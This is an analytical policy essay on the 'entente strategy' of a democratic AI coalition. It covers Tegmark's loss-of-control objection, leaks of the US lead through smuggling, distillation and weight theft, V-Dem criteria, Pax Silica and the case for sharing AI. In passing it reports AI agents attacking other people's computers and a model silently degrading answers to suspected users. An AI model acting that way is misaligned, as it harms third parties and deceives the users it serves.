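Tegmark objects to the first premise of the entente strategy. He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows how to control it. By AGI he means AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The winner of the race would then gain no advantage, because it could not control what it had built. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race". He also thinks that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly respond in kind, and both will cut corners on safety.

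Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers could not deploy AGI until they had quantified its risk and shown that it was low enough, and the rules would also restrict risky development. Tegmark gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% per year. He believes the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, without needing to trust one another, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine.

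Amodei replies that the risk depends on how people build the system. He believes developers can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. As thezvi complains, Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how he would find out in time that he was wrong. One of Tegmark's readers replied more usefully that the disagreement depends on whether losing control of AI is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a lasting dictatorship more than losing control of AI may accept a risk that Tegmark would not.

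The events of 2026 have strengthened Tegmark's side of this dispute. OpenAI presumably regarded its agents as tools until they began attacking other people's computers, and Amodei now gives that incident as a reason to slow down. But the incident also exposes a weakness in Tegmark's proposal, because if a developer can't tell in advance which systems it will be able to control, a regulator will struggle to write a rule that allows tools and forbids everything else. His appeal to self-interest also works only on governments that share his fear, since a government convinced that it can control the system has no such reason to hold back.

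Anthropic also argues that a close race is the most dangerous kind. If Chinese models are nearly as good, American companies will feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would remove that pressure, but it would not make anyone use the extra time well, which is why the proposals for outside evaluators and limits on pace are so important to the revised argument.

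### Countries outside the coalition

Jordan Ryan, who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, disputes the fifth premise in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan observes that Amodei's June essay mentions developing countries once, as places to which the coalition might bring benefits, and gives them no part in writing the rules. Yet an engineered disease would cross the coalition's border, and many developing countries are among the most exposed to the dangers because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defences.

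Ryan also objects on practical grounds. Any system for managing these risks needs inspectors who can see where the dangerous work is happening, and some of it will happen outside the coalition. The system also needs governments to comply, which they are less likely to do if they had no say in the rules. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors as models that countries designed for rivals as well as friends. For AI, he proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with wide membership that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

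Amodei's coalition is open to new members, but that only partly answers Ryan, because a country that joins later has to accept standards that the founders have already set. A better reply is that universal agreement may take too long. Ryan himself recalls that ten years of work on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and he concludes that governments should begin early. But if Amodei is even roughly right about the pace of AI, a small group would have to act before a universal body could agree on much.

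The two plans are compatible, since a coalition could control chip exports while its members negotiated in New York. Ryan's complaint about benefits is harder to answer. The entente strategy uses access to AI as a reward for supporting the coalition, so a poor country that stays neutral between the United States and China might get less access, even if its need is great.

### How the lead leaks

Everything so far assumes the fourth premise, that democracies can keep a lead. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, and stresses that it shrank while Washington was tightening its export controls. It also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

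Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now. A rough calculation suggests that this is at least possible. In early 2025 Amodei said in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. A follower with a seventh of the compute could match the leader's current best model once the cost had fallen sevenfold. At Amodei's rate, that would take about 17 months (4^1.4 ≈ 7).

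Anthropic cites a study projecting that the American advantage will reach about 11 to one if the United States strengthens its restrictions. The same calculation gives 21 months for that ratio. If China's compute also doubled every year, the two figures in months would fall to about 11 and 14.

All of these are much longer than the gap either Anthropic or Asia Society reports. The calculation is crude, partly because it assumes both countries put the same share of their chips into their best model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers around the world, and the rest are split among competing firms. But leaks probably also explain some of the difference.

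Chinese companies get access to restricted chips through smuggling and by renting computers abroad. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's compute, and US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally import. The Commerce Department's November rule targets such rentals.

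China will find it hard to replace these chips with its own. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia this year and 2% as much in 2027.

The models also leak through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. In a September advisory, the FBI and two other US agencies called these efforts "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the claims as groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KNBA. The technique is indeed common, but the dispute is about using false accounts and copying a competitor's model without permission.

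Distillation also complicates Anthropic's own plan. In its favourable scenario, American AI becomes the backbone of the world economy. But any foreign customer could be a cover for distillation, so the companies would have to check far more accounts. A developer would find it difficult to sell its model around the world and still protect its lead.

Theft of the weights would be worse than either leak, because the thief would have the whole model at once. It is also the hardest to measure, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its files and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. Amodei wants the law to require strong security for the weights of advanced models. That security would be worth having even if the rest of the entente strategy failed.

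Anthropic and Asia Society can both explain the narrow gap. Asia Society takes it as a sign that denying chips does not work. Anthropic takes it as a sign that the controls have loopholes, and says that China would already have caught up without them. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence. There is some risk of that here, because Anthropic could explain almost any gap this way. It also has a commercial interest in rules that hold back its Chinese competitors. But it does cite some independent evidence. Executives at top Chinese AI companies have complained that a chip shortage is holding them back, and they blame the export controls. A better test will come in 2027, if the United States enforces its newer rules. If smuggling and remote access fall sharply and the gap still stays at a few months,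 Anthropic's explanation would be hard to defend.

Slowing American AI development might shrink the country's lead less than expected. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that open models from other countries have improved partly because of American models, so slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too. The author calls this speculation.

### What a few months can buy

Amodei's comparison of marines to swordsmen assumed a three-year lead. Anthropic's goal is a lead of one to two years. The present lead is probably several months at most, which is still useful for some things.

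A lead helps most where people can act on a new ability quickly. The Firefox developers needed only a month to make their repairs, so a lead of three or four months lets defenders fix a great deal of software before attackers abroad have an equally good model. A lead is also useful for attack. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new military or hacking ability to use within weeks, which would give the leader time to break into networks that its rivals could not yet defend.

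A lead of a few months helps much less where the work is slow. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators in the United States or Europe, according to Amodei, and Congress can take several years to pass a law. A rival three months behind in AI will have matched today's best model long before an army could replace its equipment. The lead is also too short for the coalition to write global rules and persuade other countries to accept them, which is one of the main things democracies do with their lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario.

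A three-month lead is also too short for the slowdown that Amodei now wants, which is an extra year or two, provided China does not overtake the United States. If American companies slowed down alone, that lead would give them roughly three months of extra testing. To get a year, the United States would have to widen the gap first or persuade China to slow down too. Widening the gap takes time, which Amodei fears is short, and persuading China requires the trust of a government that he wants to deny chips. Thezvi is more relaxed, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.

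Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead matter more. If AI systems did most of the work of building better ones, whoever started three months earlier might keep pulling further ahead, especially with more chips to run experiments. Anthropic makes this argument in the 2028 paper, saying that an advantage in compute turns into an advantage in methods. This is the best reason to think that months could be decisive, though distillation and theft would let a rival share in the gains. But the law that Amodei proposed in November includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Democracies that adopted them would give up the process most likely to turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

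## Which states would count as trusted democracies, and who decides?

Amodei would open a coalition of democracies to any country that meets its standards. The US government has not published standards for a "trusted partner". Officials and commentators use three different tests, often without saying which one they mean.

Some ask whether a country is a democracy, which suggests how its government would use AI on its own people. Others ask whether it has a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, which is a better guide to whose side it would take in a war. A third group asks whether it has something the AI supply chain needs, such as minerals, chip factories, electricity or money, and whether it would keep the technology from rivals. Japan passes all three tests, but many other countries pass one and fail another, so whether they count as trusted depends on which test is used.

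### How V-Dem sorts countries

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Experts on each country answer detailed questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically answer each question, so that no one person's view decides the result. The project combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1.

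The Electoral Democracy Index covers free and fair elections, along with the freedoms of speech and association that make elections meaningful. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use a related scheme that sorts 179 countries into four types:

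- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the executive. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are in this group.
- An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or people have too little freedom to speak and organise. India, Hungary and Singapore are here.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedoms. The United States is here, with Britain and Canada.
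- A liberal democracy also has effective limits on the executive and protects civil liberties. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Switzerland qualify.

These classifications are for the end of 2025, the year the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. They predate Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, so Hungary's classification may change in the next edition.

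Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries arbitrary, in a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, because countries on opposite sides can be quite similar. For example, on the part of the liberal index that covers courts, the legislature and civil liberties, Singapore scored 0.77 and the United States 0.75, a difference within the margin of error. On the electoral index, however, Singapore scored only 0.43 and the United States 0.74. A foreign bank choosing where to sign a contract might care mostly about the first measure, and an opposition politician about the second.

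### Five hard cases

The table puts five difficult countries through all three tests. The numbers are scores on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for 2025.

| State | Is it a democracy? | Does it have a mutual-defence treaty with the US? | Does the AI supply chain need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No, a closed autocracy (0.08) | No | Yes, for money, energy and data centres |
| Singapore | No, an electoral autocracy (0.36) | No | Yes, for chip factories, data centres and its port |
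| India | No, an electoral autocracy (0.26) | No | Partly, for its engineers and huge market |
| Hungary | No, an electoral autocracy (0.32) | Yes, through NATO | Hardly |
| United States | Yes, but no longer a liberal one (0.57) | It is the other party to these treaties | Yes, though it depends on Taiwan for most leading chips |

Hungary and the Emirates could each qualify under a different rule. Suppose a US developer built a model that searches camera footage for a wanted person, and Washington allowed sales only to NATO governments. Hungary's police could buy it, but police in Switzerland, which ranks fourth in the world on the liberal index, could not. If Washington instead chose buyers by their role in the supply chain, it might approve a sale to the police in Abu Dhabi because the Emirates had paid for a data centre.

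People often call India the world's largest democracy, but V-Dem's experts scored it below Hungary, and Indian officials have rejected ratings of this kind. A coalition that adopted V-Dem's label would have to call this country of 1.4 billion people an autocracy, even though the United States wants its support against China. That gives diplomats a reason to prefer a vaguer word such as "trusted".

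The United States would easily qualify for a coalition open to electoral democracies. A coalition limited to liberal democracies would exclude it, along with Britain, Canada and Israel, but would admit Seychelles. That coalition would have much less AI to share, because so many of the best models are trained in the United States.

The best test depends on what the coalition is sharing. Whether a country is a democracy matters most for tools that a government could use against its own citizens, while a treaty matters most for military tools. The supply-chain test mostly selects countries that have something the United States wants, which is a weak reason to trust them, even if it is a good reason to trade with them.

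### Pax Silica

The coalition Washington has built relies mainly on the supply-chain test. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories behind AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) adds that the initiative aims to make the world less dependent on China. Its architect, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, also wants to sell American technology. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that American-led systems must become "the global default".

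Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Despite its chip factories, Taiwan attended only as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Qatar joined in January, as MeriTalk reported, and India in February. The membership fits US ambassador Sergio Gor's description of the group as a coalition of capabilities better than Helberg's talk of "free people" joining forces. Both men spoke at India's signing, according to The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026).

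By 25 June the members also included the Emirates, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, several European countries and the European Union itself, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). That list did not name Hungary separately. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories, as well as 35 countries supporting a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The statement commits those countries to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

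On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The United States signed with four of its treaty allies (Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea) and with Israel, India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed. V-Dem classes four of the ten governments as autocracies. The declaration calls the signatories "aligned partners" and never mentions democracy.

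Members can hope for technology partnerships, factory jobs and a place in AI supply chains, Business Standard reports. Much of this is still a promise. The San Francisco text proposes five working groups, on subjects from AI adoption to supply chain security. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that could speed up approved shipments.

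The State Department told Business Standard that trusted partners in Pax Silica can't be "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. The obvious target is China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan became a founding member three weeks after its minister went to Washington to join Pax Silica, and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is considering joining too. The department has not explained how much engagement is "substantive". If it applies this rule strictly, Singapore could lose its trusted status for joining the Chinese organisation, while the Emirates, a closed autocracy, would keep its own.

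Joining Pax Silica did not secure access to frontier models. The June directive cut off users in two founding members, Japan and Britain. The EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while Fable was still switched off. The San Francisco text comes closest to a promise in its preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but do not commit to providing it. Access did not require membership either, since Anthropic reportedly extended Mythos to Switzerland, which is not on The National's list.

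A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding from this that they should join Pax Silica, work with American systems where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the events of June support it.

### When one executive decides

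Several American offices, all of which answer to the president, now decide who is trusted. The State Department invites countries into Pax Silica, the Commerce Department can cut off access to a model by letter, and the White House reportedly approves the lists for early access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the result as a layered West in which one ally gets broad access, another gets a little and a third gets none.

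The institutions of the country that builds the models matter at least as much as those of the countries that receive them, because members need to know they will still have access next year. Courts and a legislature can give them some assurance, since a president can't easily act alone to revoke access guaranteed by law. If the president decides alone, members can rely only on the president's promise, however democratic the other members are.

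American checks of this kind weakened sharply in 2025. According to V-Dem, the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the project's more than 25,000 yearly scores, which go back to 1789, show a larger one-year drop. Nord and colleagues find that the score for Congress's constraints on the executive fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century. The scores for elections hardly moved, but V-Dem updates those only in election years, so they still reflect the 2024 vote.

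Supporters of the administration may suspect that academics marked it down because they dislike it. There is some evidence against this. The principal investigators who wrote the commentary accuse the report of inflated language and of overstating the global decline, but they still call the American drop the year's "big story". However, the commentary and the report rely on the same experts, who could still share a bias.

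The argument would hold even if V-Dem were wrong about 2025. When the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a newly elected government was changing a policy its predecessor had made by executive action, which is normal in a democracy. A healthy democracy can still be an unreliable supplier if its laws leave decisions about supply entirely to whoever holds office. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment make a similar complaint in Business Standard, writing that access to advanced AI in countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

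The members could decide together instead, but groups decide slowly. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. If the jailbreak had let anyone attack a power station, waiting for 25 governments to vote would have been reckless, and explaining the flaw to all of them would have made a leak more likely. Groups that need everyone's consent are even slower. Sweden, which ranks second on V-Dem's liberal index, applied to join NATO in May 2022, but Türkiye and Hungary delayed its entry until March 2024.

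The need for speed is a good reason to let one government act first, but a much weaker reason to let it keep acting alone. Eighteen days was enough time for officials to show their evidence to a few allied experts, such as the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute. If an emergency power expired unless others confirmed it, the government using it could still act almost as fast.

### What a defensible test would need

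A coalition would first have to publish its criteria, with different ones for different kinds of access. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2021) is a partial precedent. In it, several governments promised to work on a voluntary, nonbinding written code for keeping surveillance software and similar tools from those who would use them for serious human rights abuses. A nonbinding code is a poor model for enforcement, but this one was about what buyers do with a technology, which outsiders can check more easily than whether a country is "trusted".

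If the criteria include a democracy rating, membership should not depend on one number. Nord and colleagues list 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side. Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit also publish ratings, which Pew Research Center compares with V-Dem's. A coalition could wait to act until a country fails two of the three ratings for two years running. That would be slow, but it would stop a small change in one score from deciding whether a country's agencies keep their access.

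The coalition should give any country it refuses or suspends written reasons and a review by someone outside the office that made the decision. Kazakhstan could then find out what "substantively engaging" means before it lost anything.

The coalition also needs a rule for members that no longer qualify, and existing groups handle this badly. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. This is easier for a coalition that shares hosted access, because it can withdraw access in steps. If a member's courts lost their independence, the coalition could cut off its police and intelligence agencies while its hospitals kept their access. The coalition should be much stricter about who gets model weights, because it could not take them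 back.

None of these steps would work against the United States, because its allies can't suspend it from using American models. Congress would have to bind the executive in advance, for instance with a law that ends any suspension of an approved partner after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it. Allies could rely on such a law only if Congress were willing to enforce it against a president, and Congress's ability to constrain the president is what weakened most in 2025.

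## What is the case for sharing advanced AI more widely?

Once a coalition has chosen its members, it must still decide how much to share with them and with everyone else. The arguments for sharing more appeal to different people. A government that cares only about its own citizens may ignore the needs of foreign patients, but it has selfish reasons to help foreigners repair their software and to keep them as customers. Countries that build no frontier models don't want to depend on another government's goodwill. Researchers make an older argument that science works better when it is done openly.

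These arguments support sharing different things. In the table, guarded access means hosted access with safeguards and a check on who the user is.

| Argument | Discoveries and warnings | Guarded access | Weights of the most dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Strongly | Yes, where people can use it | No |
| Common defence | Strongly | Yes, for teams able to make repairs | No |
| Influence | Weakly | Strongly | Only if a rival already offers similar weights |
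| Protection from domination | Partly | Only if the provider can't end it at will | Yes, for a guarded copy held by an ally |
| Open research | Yes, above all on safety | Yes, for outside safety researchers | No |

### More good where people have less

The same medicine often does more good where people have fewer alternatives. Suppose an AI system finds an antibiotic for a drug-resistant infection that 10,000 people catch each year in each of two countries, one rich and one poor. (All the numbers here are invented.) Hospitals in the rich country have other drugs and intensive care, so the antibiotic lowers the risk of death only from 5% to 3% and saves 200 people. In the poor country it lowers the risk from 30% to 15% and saves 1,500. If factories could make only 10,000 courses, sending them all to the poor country would save 1,300 more people than sending them all to the rich one.

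The formula is not scarce in this way, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls software and knowledge of algorithms "non-rival goods" for the same reason. If the company publishes the formula, factories can supply both countries and save 1,700 people.

A similar argument applies to money. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a given percentage rise in income adds about the same amount to anyone's well-being. If farming advice from an AI model is worth $100 a year, it adds 10% to an income of $1,000 but only 0.2% to an income of $50,000. Under this assumption, the poorer person's gain in well-being is about 48 times as large (ln 1.1 ÷ ln 1.002 ≈ 48).

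These gains depend on the help reaching people. If only one in ten patients in the poor country gets to a clinic that can diagnose the infection, the antibiotic saves 150 people there, fewer than in the rich country. That might be a reason to send scarce pills elsewhere first, but not to withhold the formula, which would still save those 150 people while taking almost nothing from anyone else. Hosted access is more like the pills, since serving a user in Malawi takes up chips that could have served someone in Ohio.

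A more serious worry is that sharing might leave companies with too little profit to fund new drugs. Bostrom describes a trade-off that economists associate with Joseph Schumpeter, in which monopoly makes today's products more expensive but its profits give companies a reason to develop new ones. He writes that if a rule requiring openness greatly slowed research, the loss would plausibly be much larger than the gain from cheaper products. But patients in poor countries usually provide little of a drug company's profit. The company could charge full price in Boston and license the drug almost at cost in Lagos, and lose little as long as the cheap pills were not resold in Boston.

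None of this requires anyone to release the weights of a dangerous model. Open models probably do have large economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite one study's estimate that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another's that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, though they acknowledge that few studies measure the benefits of open-weight models themselves. But a farmer who wants advice about seeds can get it from an ordinary open model that can't hack into a bank.

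### Allies run the same software

A hospital in Ohio and one in Hamburg may use the same operating system and buy from the same suppliers. If only the American hospital has fixed a flaw in that system, an attacker could break into the German one, find its login for an American equipment supplier, and use it to enter the supplier's network. Malware can also spread by itself. In 2017 attackers hid a program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon disrupted companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck.

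In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

European officials had been worried since April. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos Preview, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. Its chief, Claudia Plattner, said that whether such powerful tools would ever be on the open market was an urgent question with profound implications for European security and sovereignty.

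The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up* reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament there was "no reason to wait" to adopt advanced cyber-defence tools and that Europe did not want to stay dependent on tools developed by others. Shortly before NATO's July summit, Estonia's ambassador for cyber policy, Helen Popp, said that allies and adversaries have the same capabilities and that what matters is who uses them better, according to the Slovenian outlet 24ur's *Umetna inteligenca v središču varnostnih razprav na prihajajočem vrhu Nata*. If she is right, denying a model to allies does little to disarm adversaries.

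The German Marshall Fund is a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. Its article *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading experts called the June order against Anthropic a self-inflicted setback that had pushed allies away and weakened collective cyber defence. It also says that trust between European and American cyber specialists stayed strong because of years of joint operations. The article proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over access before they cause more friction.

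In an open letter, more than 100 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the US government to lift the June order. They wrote that defenders had to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Many of the signatories run or work for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in getting the model back.

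Some Europeans were less troubled. Trusted Future's *Less Talk, More Security* reports that most people at the GlobSec security forum in Prague accepted Europe's limited access to Mythos as rational.

The argument also assumes that defenders could make use of the model. Anthropic said in May that the companies in Project Glasswing had found more than ten thousand flaws, though it did not publish the underlying data. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that finding flaws is now easier than confirming that they are real, writing repairs and installing them. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) that many organisations lack the capacity for this work. A small telephone company that received a list of 300 flaws might fix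 ten, and anyone who stole the list could exploit the rest.

This is a good reason to share finished repairs as well as access. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends open-source repairs for flaws that many users share, while other flaws need custom repairs. A power company that wrote its own control software has no outside vendor to fix it, so it needs the model or help from an agency that has it. Repairs may also be getting faster. The German Marshall Fund article says that average repair times fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, though it does not show that the scanning caused the fall.

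Organizations with access to a model can share what they find with it, even where the model itself can't be shared. Anthropic lets Glasswing members pass their findings to outside security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that allies sometimes obstruct sharing themselves, because laws that require companies to keep data inside a country can stop them from sending details of an attack abroad.

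The EU was slow to get access to the model itself. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides negotiated for months over what ENISA could do with it, and the June order made the talks harder. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If the Five Eyes were right in June that a wave of attacks was only months away, the negotiations used up much of the time ENISA had to prepare.

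### Customers can go elsewhere

Jamison (2026) argues that if the United States blocks legitimate foreign customers from using its AI, they will turn to its competitors. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, he argues that the country became the world's technological leader by making products that people everywhere wanted to use. Users give a developer data and feedback, and other companies build software around a popular model, which makes it more useful. Countries that depend on American technology are also more likely to adopt American technical standards. Jamison accepts restrictions on adversaries and on models with clear military uses.

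China's open-weight models are the most obvious alternative, because anyone can download them without a government's permission. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2 while Fable was switched off. Business Standard reports that in September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Even in Japan, a close US ally, one professor expects people to use the cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

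It is uncertain how good a substitute these models are. Jamison writes that a Chinese model released in June may match Mythos in cybersecurity. According to the German Marshall Fund article, however, the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. If they do, a company that wants help with ordinary programming could switch to them.

China also promises members of its World AI Cooperation Organisation a say in setting standards for AI. The organisation has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Separately, China has given grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research lab AidData.

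Countries clearly have an alternative, but this evidence doesn't show that American restrictions drove them to it. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion for a data centre project involving Nvidia. Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia. These countries seem to be adding a second supplier rather than replacing the first. Most customers also didn't have enough time to rebuild their products around another model during the 18 days without Fable.

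In July, Jamison cited recent reports that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on China's most advanced models, which would let foreigners use them only under restrictive conditions. He treats the reports as unconfirmed, but argues that if they are true, American companies have a chance to win over users whom China turns away.

But the same reports weaken his warning. If neither country sells its best models freely, a bank that the United States refuses can't get an equally good model from China, so the United States loses less influence by refusing. Some alternatives would remain, because Beijing can't recall weights that Chinese developers have already published, and the French company Mistral released a model in October that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. Jamison also points out that alternative suppliers tend to stay in business after export restrictions end. A customer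 who has paid to switch has little reason to pay again to switch back.

The argument from influence mainly supports reliable hosted access to models that are good enough for most work. It gives a government less reason to publish discoveries, because a hospital that makes an antibiotic from a free formula may be grateful but does not become a customer. Where a Chinese company has already released a model's weights, an American developer has a commercial reason to release similar ones, because some users want a copy they can run themselves, but this reason does not extend to a model far more dangerous than anything its rivals have published.

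### Depending on another state's goodwill

Jamison hopes to increase American prosperity and influence by "addicting global consumers to the U.S. tech stack". Those consumers may object, because a state that can cut off something its allies need has power over them even if it never does so. Political philosophers call this domination. In Philip Pettit's account, people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind.

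Suppose Denmark's hospitals and power companies all depend on an American model to protect their networks, and Washington wants Denmark to lower a tax on American technology companies. The Danish negotiators remember what happened in June, so they may give up more than they otherwise would, even if no American official threatens anything. An outsider would find no evidence of coercion.

Before NATO's summit in Ankara, IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* reported that many people saw American control of AI as a powerful advantage for Trump, and that European governments worried they could lose access if Washington's political priorities changed. There is little public evidence that the United States has traded access to a model for a concession. The closest case is probably the State Department's warning to Pax Silica partners about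 rival initiatives, but membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to models.

A company can also interfere with hosted access without telling the user. Anthropic apologised on 11 June after it became known that Fable 5 had silently limited its answers to people suspected of trying to copy the company's technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Preventing such copying is reasonable, but a foreign hospital wrongly suspected of it might have blamed its own engineers for the poor results, and could not have appealed against a restriction it didn't know about.

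Removing the provider's power to cut off access would also remove what makes hosted access safe. If criminals take over an allied agency's account, the provider has to be able to close it within minutes. A provider can keep that ability without having the right to cut off a whole country whenever it likes. A contract could let it suspend a single account immediately if there is evidence of misuse, but require notice and reasons before it ended access for the country's other users.

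Some allies can also retaliate. The German Marshall Fund article notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are crucial to the chip supply, and argues that export controls on frontier AI can't work without such partners. If Washington cut off Dutch users, the Netherlands could in principle hold back the machines that chipmakers need. This mutual dependence probably restrains both sides, but it doesn't protect countries such as Portugal or Ghana, which have much less to withhold.

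Allies can reduce their dependence by using several suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that one speaker suggested Europe learn from India, which has dealt with geopolitical shocks without an alliance to rely on. She recommended diversification and partnerships that can survive such shocks, rather than isolation. Some European agencies are already changing suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for processing large amounts of data. But replacing data software is much easier than replacing a frontier model.

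Of the five arguments, this one most supports sharing weights. An ally with a copy on its own computers could keep using the model whatever the US government decided. The developer could let the ally keep a copy under heavy guard without publishing the weights for everyone, though each extra copy would be another that someone could steal. The ally's independence would also last only until the next model came out, when it would have to ask again.

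### Doing the research in the open

Bostrom wrote his paper when leading developers such as Google and Facebook regularly published their latest methods. He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific insights. He considers almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term, because more people can use existing methods at little cost and researchers at different companies repeat less of one another's work. He also expects faster AI progress to bring economic gains that probably outweigh the harms, at least until systems become extremely advanced.

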